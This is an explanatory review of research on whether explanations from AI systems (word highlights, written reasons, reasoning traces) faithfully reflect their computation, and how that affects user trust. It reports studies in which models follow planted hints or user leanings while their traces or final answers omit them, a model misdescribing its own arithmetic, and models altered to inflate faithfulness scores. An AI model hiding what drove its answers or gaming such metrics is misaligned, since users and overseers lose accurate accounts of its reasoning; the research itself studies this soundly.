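# How the Faithfulness of Text Explanations Affects User Trust in AI

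## Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

AI systems that classify text or answer questions often attach an explanation to the output. A content filter may mark the words that counted against a message, and a chatbot may give reasons in a paragraph or show the steps it wrote out before answering. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the system to its output. Many explanations that readers find convincing are not faithful. Researchers in natural language processing and human-computer interaction study how to measure faithfulness, whether readers can perceive it, and whether it changes readers' trust in the system and which answers they accept.

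### A flagged message

Suppose a sports club uses a classifier, a model that labels each post on its message board "offensive" or "acceptable". A member writes: "I could kill for a slice of the cake the referee brought." The classifier flags the post as offensive because of the word "referee". Its training examples came from football forums, where most posts about referees were abusive, so it learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. It would have accepted the post if the member had written "treasurer" instead of "referee".

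The club's moderator sees the flag with one of two explanations. The first marks the word "referee", which is the real cause but looks like a malfunction. The second is the sentence "This post uses violent language about a person", which a human moderator in a hurry might have written but which has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible the explanation seems to a human reader. In this example, the marked word is a faithful but implausible explanation, while the sentence is plausible but unfaithful. Correctness is whether the model's answer is true, and this answer is false because nobody threatened anyone. Small changes to the post produce every combination of the three properties. Suppose the classifier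 also learned to react to "moron" but learned nothing about rats.

| Explanation | The flag is wrong | The flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | "I am such a moron, I forgot the cake." The word "moron" caused the flag, and the explanation marks it. | "Shut up, you moron." The cause and the marked word are again "moron". |
| Faithful, implausible | The cake post, with "referee" marked. | "The referee is a thieving rat." The cause is "referee", and the explanation marks it. |
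| Unfaithful, plausible | The cake post, with "uses violent language about a person". | The rat post, with "insults a person". |
| Unfaithful, implausible | The cake post, with "slice of" marked. | The rat post, with "is a" marked. |

The rat post with "insults a person" is the hardest case for a moderator. The flag is correct, and so is the explanation as a statement about the post. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the insult played no part in the classifier's decision. A moderator who compares the explanation with the post will find nothing wrong, and won't learn that the classifier will also flag posts that thank the referee.

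The two definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whose opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked the field to stop conflating the two properties. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will diverge from what the model did. Even "referee" is a simplification, since a real classifier gives some weight to every word in the post. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as all-or-nothing, graded either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

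### Highlights, written explanations and reasoning traces

Text explanations come in three common forms. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates all three with the same fact-checking example, a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight explanation marks the input words said to have mattered most to the output. Here, these could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, for instance that the riots happened in Los Angeles County and that no American county has more people. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer.

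The forms are produced differently, so they can go wrong in different ways. Highlights are usually computed by a separate method once the output exists, for example by deleting one word at a time and recording how much the output changes. That makes them post-hoc explanations, meaning explanations produced after the output they explain. Written explanations may come before, after or together with the answer, and from the same model or another. Jacovi and Goldberg single out the case where an additional text generator learns from human-written explanations. Such training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, but doesn't require them to reflect the computation that produced the answer.

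Reasoning traces look safer because they precede the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that people often read them as "provenance explanations", records of how the answer arose, despite evidence that they need not be faithful, or even meaningful to a human reader. Sun points out that researchers introduced chains of thought more to raise accuracy than to explain answers.

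People who use current chatbots mostly see written explanations and summaries of reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues do not include highlights in their list of explanation types for these products; highlights are used more with classifiers and in research. Raw traces have also become rare. OpenAI states in its developer documentation, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose the raw reasoning and that developers receive a summary only if they ask for one. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that developers using newer models get no thinking text by default. Google describes the thought summaries of its Gemini models as "synthesized versions" of the raw thoughts.

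Before this change of policy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, according to Anthropic's older guide, *Extended thinking*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed its raw thoughts. When Google withdrew them, developers complained that they could no longer diagnose wrong outputs, as VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Anthropic says it summarises thinking to prevent misuse. Open models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss still provide raw traces, which is why Palod and colleagues used R1.

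A trace may not accurately describe the model's computation, and a summary of the trace may introduce further errors. A user who reads an accurate summary of an unfaithful trace is no better informed about the model than one who reads a careless summary of a faithful trace, and neither user can tell which they have read.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of trust comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of both uncertainty and vulnerability. A moderator who has read the cake post and knows it is harmless does not depend on the classifier's output, so trust hardly arises.

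Reliance is how a user acts on a system's output, by accepting, rejecting or checking it. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes their intention to rely on the system, but circumstances often prevent them from acting on that intention. For example, operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of accepted answers.

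People can rely on automation too much, which is usually called misuse, or too little, which is called disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Palod and colleagues measure one failure of appropriate reliance, false trust, as the share of the answers a user judged correct that are wrong. If a user judges ten answers correct and four of them are wrong, false trust is 40%.

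An explanation that only raises trust has not necessarily helped the user. Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, and that it should have good resolution, meaning that it closely follows differences in capability. A user whose trust has poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one almost equally. If faithful explanations help users, one would expect them to improve resolution.

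Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition on where trust comes from. They call what the user trusts the system to do a contract. For the club's moderator, it might be "flags only offensive posts". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. This can be tested, because warranted trust would change if the system's trustworthiness changed.

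Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so the two go together, but the interface does not make the predictions right. If users trust the model because of its interface, their trust would not change if someone crippled the model. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. They base a three-step experiment on this idea: measure trust, damage or improve the model (or replace it with an oracle that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

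*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) observes that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, if a user trusts an accurate chatbot because it writes well, that trust is appropriate only by luck. Fluent written explanations can win trust in much the same way as an attractive interface. If a model wrote equally smooth reasons for its right and wrong answers, such a user would keep trusting it after its accuracy fell.

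Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that its errors cluster in certain kinds of input. The user can then trust the model on some inputs and overrule it on others, even though its accuracy has not changed.

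A faithful explanation can also lower trust, and sometimes it should. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust based on a model's reasoning arises only when the user understands the true reasoning process and that process matches what the user considers good reasoning. The moderator who sees "referee" marked understands the model's reasoning but does not consider it good. The resulting distrust is warranted, and Jacovi and colleagues count it as a desirable outcome.

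### Why approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which explanations are good measures plausibility, not faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of true explanations to score against. Human annotators' reasons cannot serve as the standard either, because they describe what the model should have done, while an explanation method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

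The premise about understanding is slightly too strong. An experimenter who plants a shortcut in a model knows at least one thing that drives its outputs, and can check whether an explanation mentions it. But the experimenter knows this from building the model, and approving of the explanation adds nothing to that knowledge. The argument still holds for ordinary readers of explanations from ordinary models.

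Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that explains its answers with a heat map, which is meant to colour words by importance. The map colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon prefer the sensible-looking maps, accept the right answers more often and perform better, although every map misrepresents what influenced the model's answer. The same effect will occur whenever explanations tend to look better for right answers than for wrong ones.

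Under the later definition of warranted trust, the users in the thought experiment have warranted trust in the model even though the heat maps are not faithful at all. If someone damaged the model, the heat maps would highlight more punctuation and users would trust the model less, so their trust tracks its trustworthiness. Warranted trust therefore does not require faithful explanations, and we cannot conclude that users perceived how faithful explanations were just because the explanations improved their decisions in a study.

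Faithfulness still matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting the stated reason has legal consequences of its own, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

### How faithfulness could reach a reader

A reader cannot look inside the model to check whether an explanation is faithful. Faithfulness could therefore affect the reader's trust only through three kinds of evidence: the explanation itself, the model's behaviour on other inputs, and what other people report about the model.

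A user may become suspicious because the explanation reads oddly, for example if it marks a comma or gives a reason that contradicts the input. If unfaithful explanations tend to look strange, the suspicion will often be right. Faithfulness here affects trust only through plausibility, so users can rely on appearance only to the extent that the two go together. They don't in the club's case, where a moderator who goes by appearance will pick the unfaithful sentence over the faithful word. Checking an explanation's statements against the post or an outside source helps establish whether they are true, but as in the rat post, a true statement can still be unfaithful.

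Users who see several cases may find that an explanation fails to predict the model's output. A moderator who believes that the classifier objects to violent language will expect it to flag "I'll murder you at chess on Tuesday" and to pass "Thanks to the referee for the cake". The classifier does the reverse, and a few such surprises are enough to discredit the explanation. They reveal low simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Simulatability is closer to faithfulness than the explanation's appearance is, but Jacovi and colleagues warn against depending on it alone, because a prediction can be right thanks to a feature that will be absent in other cases. Judging it also takes time and repeated cases, which someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads one explanation doesn't have.

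A reader may also learn how faithful an explanation is from a researcher, an auditor or a score on the screen. Jacovi and colleagues accept that expert opinion can give a non-expert grounds for trust, but add that whether the expert deserves belief is then a matter of trust between people. Even experts do not observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, and Sun notes that the results can vary with the task and the model. A reader cannot tell whether a faithfulness score is sound, and may well adjust their trust to it even when it is mistaken.

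## Measuring whether highlighted words are faithful

Researchers cannot directly observe which words mattered to a model, so they test highlights by changing the input. They delete the highlighted words, run the model on the remaining text, and compare the new output with the original. If the highlights are faithful, the output should change. They also run the model on only the highlighted words, which should leave the output about the same.

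### Two deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these tests their usual form. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and factual claims, in which human annotators marked the words that support the right answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. The two scores are:

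- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose the sports club's classifier gives the cake post a probability of 0.90 of being offensive, and the explanation marks "referee". Without that word the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. The word alone gets 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so both results are good. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.) If the explanation had marked "slice of" instead, deleting those words might leave the probability at 0.89, and the two words alone might get 0.10, so comprehensiveness would be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.80.

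A highlight can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. For example, a post might contain both "moron" and "referee", either of which is enough to trigger a flag. Highlighting only "moron" gives excellent sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because "referee" keeps the probability high after "moron" is removed. The highlight is incomplete, but the word it marks did matter. If a model instead reacts only to two words together, such as "not" and "funny", highlighting one of them gives high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, because deleting that word changes the output but keeping it alone does not reproduce the output.

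Most highlight methods give every word an importance score, so the tester must decide how many of the top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues use the average number of words that annotators marked in each dataset. They also average the faithfulness scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, so that the result depends less on one cut-off. Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over four shares between 5 and 50%.

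Label agreement is a coarser test that only checks whether the shortened text gets the same label. In the cake example, deleting "referee" changes the label to "acceptable", while "referee" alone still gets "offensive". *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) compares the new labels with those the model gave to the full texts, not with the correct labels. Label agreement is easy to understand, and Papenmeier and colleagues use it in a study of user trust described later. But it ignores a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 and counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a complete change.

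Deleting half of a text often changes the output whichever words are removed, so a raw score means little by itself. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also score random highlights for comparison. For film reviews, they report results for three real methods. Attention highlights are based on the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Gradient highlights are based on how much the output changes when the numbers representing each word change slightly. LIME runs the model on many partly deleted copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

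| Highlights | Agreement with human-marked words (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods clearly beat random highlights on both deletion tests. LIME does best, but it has an advantage because it finds important words by deleting words, much as the tests do. A high score may therefore show that a highlight method resembles the test rather than that it is faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the standing objections to deletion tests.

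### Words that human annotators marked

The first column of numbers in the table measures plausibility because, as Jacovi and Goldberg explained, annotators mark what should support the label, not what the model used. An annotator looking for offensive words in the cake post might mark "kill" or nothing, and the faithful highlight on "referee" would then get no credit.

DeYoung and colleagues draw the same distinction. On the reports of medical trials, attention highlights scored 0.506 for agreement with human-marked words, against 0.014 for random highlights. Yet deleting the attention highlights raised the model's probability by 0.002, when deleting words the model relied on should lower it. That model was poor at its task, so there may have been little to explain. But on the film reviews, where the model was very accurate, attention also agreed best with annotators and yet had the lowest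 comprehensiveness of the three non-random methods. The two measures do not always conflict, since LIME came first on both when the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein score faithfulness, agreement with annotators, simulatability and complexity separately. They compare highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, using two models and two datasets. A pair of phrases contains more words than a single-word highlight, so they delete the same number of words for every type and add a random baseline. Their deletion tests use label agreement.

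Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, and pairs of words in the other 5. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12. They also agreed with annotators more than single words did, and single words often agreed with annotators less than random highlights did. Sun and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness trades off against agreement with annotators. They attribute the low comprehensiveness of phrases to the extra words, which make a phrase readable but often don't affect the output. A designer who picks the highlights that look best to people may therefore pick less faithful ones.

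Some studies nevertheless report agreement with annotators as faithfulness, and a hate-speech study discussed later uses human-marked words as its ground truth. This is convenient because datasets such as ERASER come with human marks.

One kind of model seems to avoid the problem by first selecting some words and then passing only those to a second model, which chooses the label. DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected words as faithful by construction, since the second model receives nothing else. But in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) note that the selecting model could pass on a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The punctuation mark would then determine the label, but a reader would learn nothing about why the review counted as positive or negative.

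### Shortened texts are unlike real texts

A film review with its most important words deleted is unlike anything a person would write. The model's training data usually included few or no such texts, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because those words are missing. Keeping only the highlighted words makes this problem worse, because the model then has to classify a few disconnected words.

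Hsia and colleagues show how much the scores depend on behaviour that users never encounter. They altered models to raise the comprehensiveness of attention highlights on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for ordinary reviews. Random highlights scored 0.65 with an altered model, compared with 0.38 for LIME with the original. A developer could therefore advertise a high score without improving the explanations, although this deliberate manipulation does not show that published scores are inflated.

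Large language models add two difficulties, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). They may refuse to answer or behave oddly when the text looks unnatural, and they may answer from memory. Suppose a chatbot reads an article and answers that Paris is the capital of France. It will give the same answer if someone deletes the relevant sentence. The test would therefore count a highlight on that sentence as unfaithful, even though the chatbot may have used the sentence when it was there and relied on memory only when it was not.

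The same limit appears in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which adapts the tests to models whose internals are inaccessible. The procedure highlights whole sentences in a source text, generates a new answer from a shortened version of the source, and uses another model to judge whether the new answer still implies the original one. Deleting the highlighted sentences had a limited effect with every highlight method, because the models could write plausible biographies from memory.

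Researchers have tried three repairs:

- **Retraining.** The tester deletes the top-ranked words from the training texts as well, and trains the model again. Shortened texts are then familiar, but as Hsia and colleagues object, the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.
- **Training on masked text.** Hase and colleagues propose adding randomly masked copies of the texts to the original training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a condition of faithfulness: masking is a valid test only for a model whose training included masked text. If the developer releases the model trained this way, the objection to retraining disappears. The repair is no help to someone who wants to test a finished model.
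- **Soft deletion.** Instead of deleting the top words outright, the tester blanks out words at random, and a word's importance score sets its chance of surviving.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that soft deletion introduces its own bias. It favours methods that give high scores to many words, because more of the text is then kept. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and the four methods got less than 0.09.

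Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Most methods then beat random scores only when more than half of the words are kept. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still got higher soft comprehensiveness than at least two real methods on each of the two main models. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words badly. Either way, the evidence is weakest for short highlights, the kind people can take in at a glance.

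### Scores from different models are hard to compare

Suppose two models each score a text by adding up points for four words. The first gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These points are the words' true importance, so a highlight method that reports them is perfectly faithful to both models. One test deletes the words one by one, starting with the most important, and averages the total drop in the model's score after each step. The drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, which average 0.90. The second model gets a better result only because it depends on fewer words.

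Edin and colleagues, who use this example, found large differences between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness score any word ordering could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. They identified eleven studies that compare such scores across models and so may have reached wrong conclusions.

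*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts an older fix that uses an empty text as the baseline. Suppose the club's classifier gives an empty post a 0.20 probability of being offensive. The full cake post raises that probability by 0.70, and "referee" alone raises it by 0.65, so normalised sufficiency is 0.65 / 0.70, or about 0.93. This corrects for the probability the model assigns to a label without any text, but not for how many words the model uses.

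Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and text, and place the actual score between them:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the four-word example, both models now score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, and a text of twelve words has 479 million possible orders. A faster search that keeps only the most promising orders gave nearly the same results, but took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

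Normalisation often changed which model appeared most faithful but rarely changed the order of highlight methods within one model. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.90 for methods and 0.25 for models. Raw scores may therefore be adequate for choosing a highlight method for a given classifier, but they are not adequate for comparing how faithful different classifiers' explanations are.

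### Different tests rank methods differently

Even for a single model and a single text, the choice of test can reverse the ranking of highlight methods. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) applied four methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on another measure, the smallest share of top-ranked words that must be deleted to change the label. A method that deletes one word at a time ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other measure.

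Chan and colleagues compared six tests of faithfulness by measuring how often each gave real highlights a better score than random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, and also needed fewer runs of the model than most of the others. The two tests based on label changes did worst. This is a reason to prefer tests based on probabilities, but beating random highlights is a minimal requirement, and a test that meets it can still rank two real methods in the wrong order. The comparison also assumes that real highlights are more faithful than random ones, which is part of what the tests were meant to establish.

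### Tests with a known answer

A better check needs cases in which the experimenter knows what the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues construct such cases with false information in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025, published in a journal in 2026). They ask a model where the football club Newport County is headquartered, and it answers "Newport" from memory. Then they add a passage placing the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a faithful highlight should show that. In other cases, the passage is irrelevant, or two passages give different false answers and the highlight should show which one the model followed.

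Sun and colleagues tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The first two were attention and integrated gradients, which refines gradient highlights. The third, feature ablation, replaces one word at a time with a blank. The fourth, their own MechLight, finds the attention head (a small component of the model) that pushes the model most strongly towards the given answer over its rival, then highlights the words that head weights most heavily.

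When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, the importance scores that feature ablation gave the top five words removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether the model had used the passage. Scores from MechLight removed 16.5%, and those from integrated gradients or attention removed about 9%. MechLight did best with two passages, but still removed only 24.9%. Every method got worse as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used.

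When the model had copied its answer from a single passage, integrated gradients often ranked the copied word among the top few. A reader would see that word, such as "Ankara", highlighted and find it convincing. But the passage's scores were on average much the same when the model had ignored it and answered from memory, so the reader can learn little from the highlight about whether the passage affected the answer.

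The deletion tests did not reliably predict these results. Sun and colleagues report deletion scores for two datasets. With one contradictory passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets for Qwen2.5-7B, but the lowest on both for Pythia-6.9B. Someone who tested only Qwen would have chosen attention, although it was among the least informative methods about where an answer came from.

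The known answers cover a narrow range of cases. The framework requires a short answer that contradicts the model's memory, so it can't assess highlights when the memory and the passage agree, or when an answer combines several passages. MechLight also needs the rival answer in advance, which is easy to supply in this experiment but not for an ordinary question to a chatbot.

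## Measuring whether written explanations are faithful

Written explanations are harder to test than highlights because there are often no particular words in the input to delete. An explanation may refer to an idea spread over the whole question, or to knowledge the question does not contain. It may also describe a method the model never used. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found ordinary addition combined with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

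In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like this that a reasoning trace should not count as an explanation until someone has tested it. Many researchers rely on traces without testing them. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% of the papers relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation or as a safety measure.

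Few testers can inspect a model as closely as Lindsey and colleagues did. Most change the question, the trace or the model's stored knowledge, then compare the result with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect.

### Planting a hint in the question

If a tester adds words to the input and the answer changes, those words helped cause the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention them. Atanasova and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023, training a separate model to make the edits. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a simpler version that inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Suppose a chatbot accepts the post "The referee brought a cake" but flags "The referee brought a suspicious cake". An explanation of the flag fails the test if it does not mention "suspicious".

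Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, biased the prompts instead of inserting single words. In one version, the right answer to every example question in the prompt had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and according to Barez and colleagues, their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

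In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option.

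The professor hint shows how the score is calculated. Twelve models answering 498 questions gave 5,976 answers with this hint, and in 2,034 of them the model switched to the professor's option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that in 1,097 of those traces the model treated the hint as a reason for its answer, so the score is 1,097 / 2,034, or 53.9%. The score excludes the other 3,942 answers. Some of the 2,034 switches may be coincidental, since a model that abandons a right answer for an unrelated reason and picks a wrong one at random will choose the hinted option one time in three.

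Across the five hints that added text, the score was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. (The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.) A model's score was only weakly related to the number of parameters it used, but varied widely with the kind of hint. Only 35.5% of the traces acknowledged a hint that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

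All these hints were misleading, which may make models more likely to comment on them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high score with misleading hints is therefore weak evidence that explanations mention the helpful influences behind right answers.

A model could also score 100% by mentioning every hint, whether or not it mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses the correlation between influence and mention over the whole dataset. For each edit, influence is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not, and mention is 1 if the explanation cites the edit and 0 if it does not. Mentioning an irrelevant edit lowers this score.

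Where the hint appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browser history. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as it might when an AI agent searches a mailbox. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm side without this information.

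When their answers matched the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer if they learned of those leanings from a tool rather than from the user's message. They were also less likely to record it if they had to infer the leanings from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Most hint tests put the hint in the question, so their scores probably overstate how much AI agents disclose in their traces.

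### Deciding whether a trace mentions the hint

Measuring faithfulness requires deciding which traces acknowledge the hint, and the method used to decide can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A list of search patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness score of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces that matched no pattern raised the score to 82.6%. The third classifier, which used Claude as the judge, gave 69.7%.

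For the professor hint, the patterns and panel accepted 97.3% of the traces, while the judge accepted 53.9%. They accepted 883 traces that the judge rejected, and the judge accepted only two that they rejected. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as independently reasoned. The patterns count the mention, but the judge's criterion is whether the trace shows signs that the answer depended on it. Because the hint changed the answer in these cases, the judge's criterion is closer to faithfulness. The mention may be enough for a reader who only needs a warning that a hint was present.

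The table shows results for eight of the 12 models as percentages of the answers that a hint changed. The last column comes from a cruder keyword search of the final answer, which is the part a user normally sees.

| Model | Trace acknowledges hint, Claude judge | Trace acknowledges hint, patterns and panel | Final answer mentions hint, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 5.3 |
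| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 29.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when responses are classified by patterns and panel, but seventh when they are classified by the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's study, depending on the classifier, and scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. This difference isn't evidence that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies used different classifiers, and the provider may have updated the model.

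Averaged over all 12 models, the keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, meaning that the models recognise the hint's influence but leave it out of their final answers. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, and a high score for the trace does not apply to the final answer.

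### Editing the reasoning trace

Because a trace comes before the answer, a tester can change it and let the model continue from the altered text. This does not work for an explanation that follows the answer, since changing it cannot affect an answer the model has already given. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such edits in 2023, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe them as follows:

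- **Early answering** cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once.
- **Adding a mistake** puts an error into one step, and the model writes the rest of the trace again.
- **Filler tokens** replace the whole trace with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part of the trace without changing its meaning, and the model writes the rest again.

If the model relied on the trace, the first three edits should change the answer and paraphrasing should not. Sun and colleagues measure how much the probability of the original answer falls, rather than only whether the answer changes. If early answering lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.55, the score is 0.35.

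Replacing the trace with dots often leaves the answer to an easy question unchanged, because the model can answer without writing out any steps. The trace then fails the test, although it may still describe the right method. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), removing steps measures whether the model needs the trace, while adding an error measures whether the trace constrains what the model writes next.

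Errors sometimes have no effect even when the model makes them itself. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model's written trace puts the longest side of a right-angled triangle at 16 when it should be 13. The model later uses 13 without correcting the error, and its final answer is right. A reader who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the trace.

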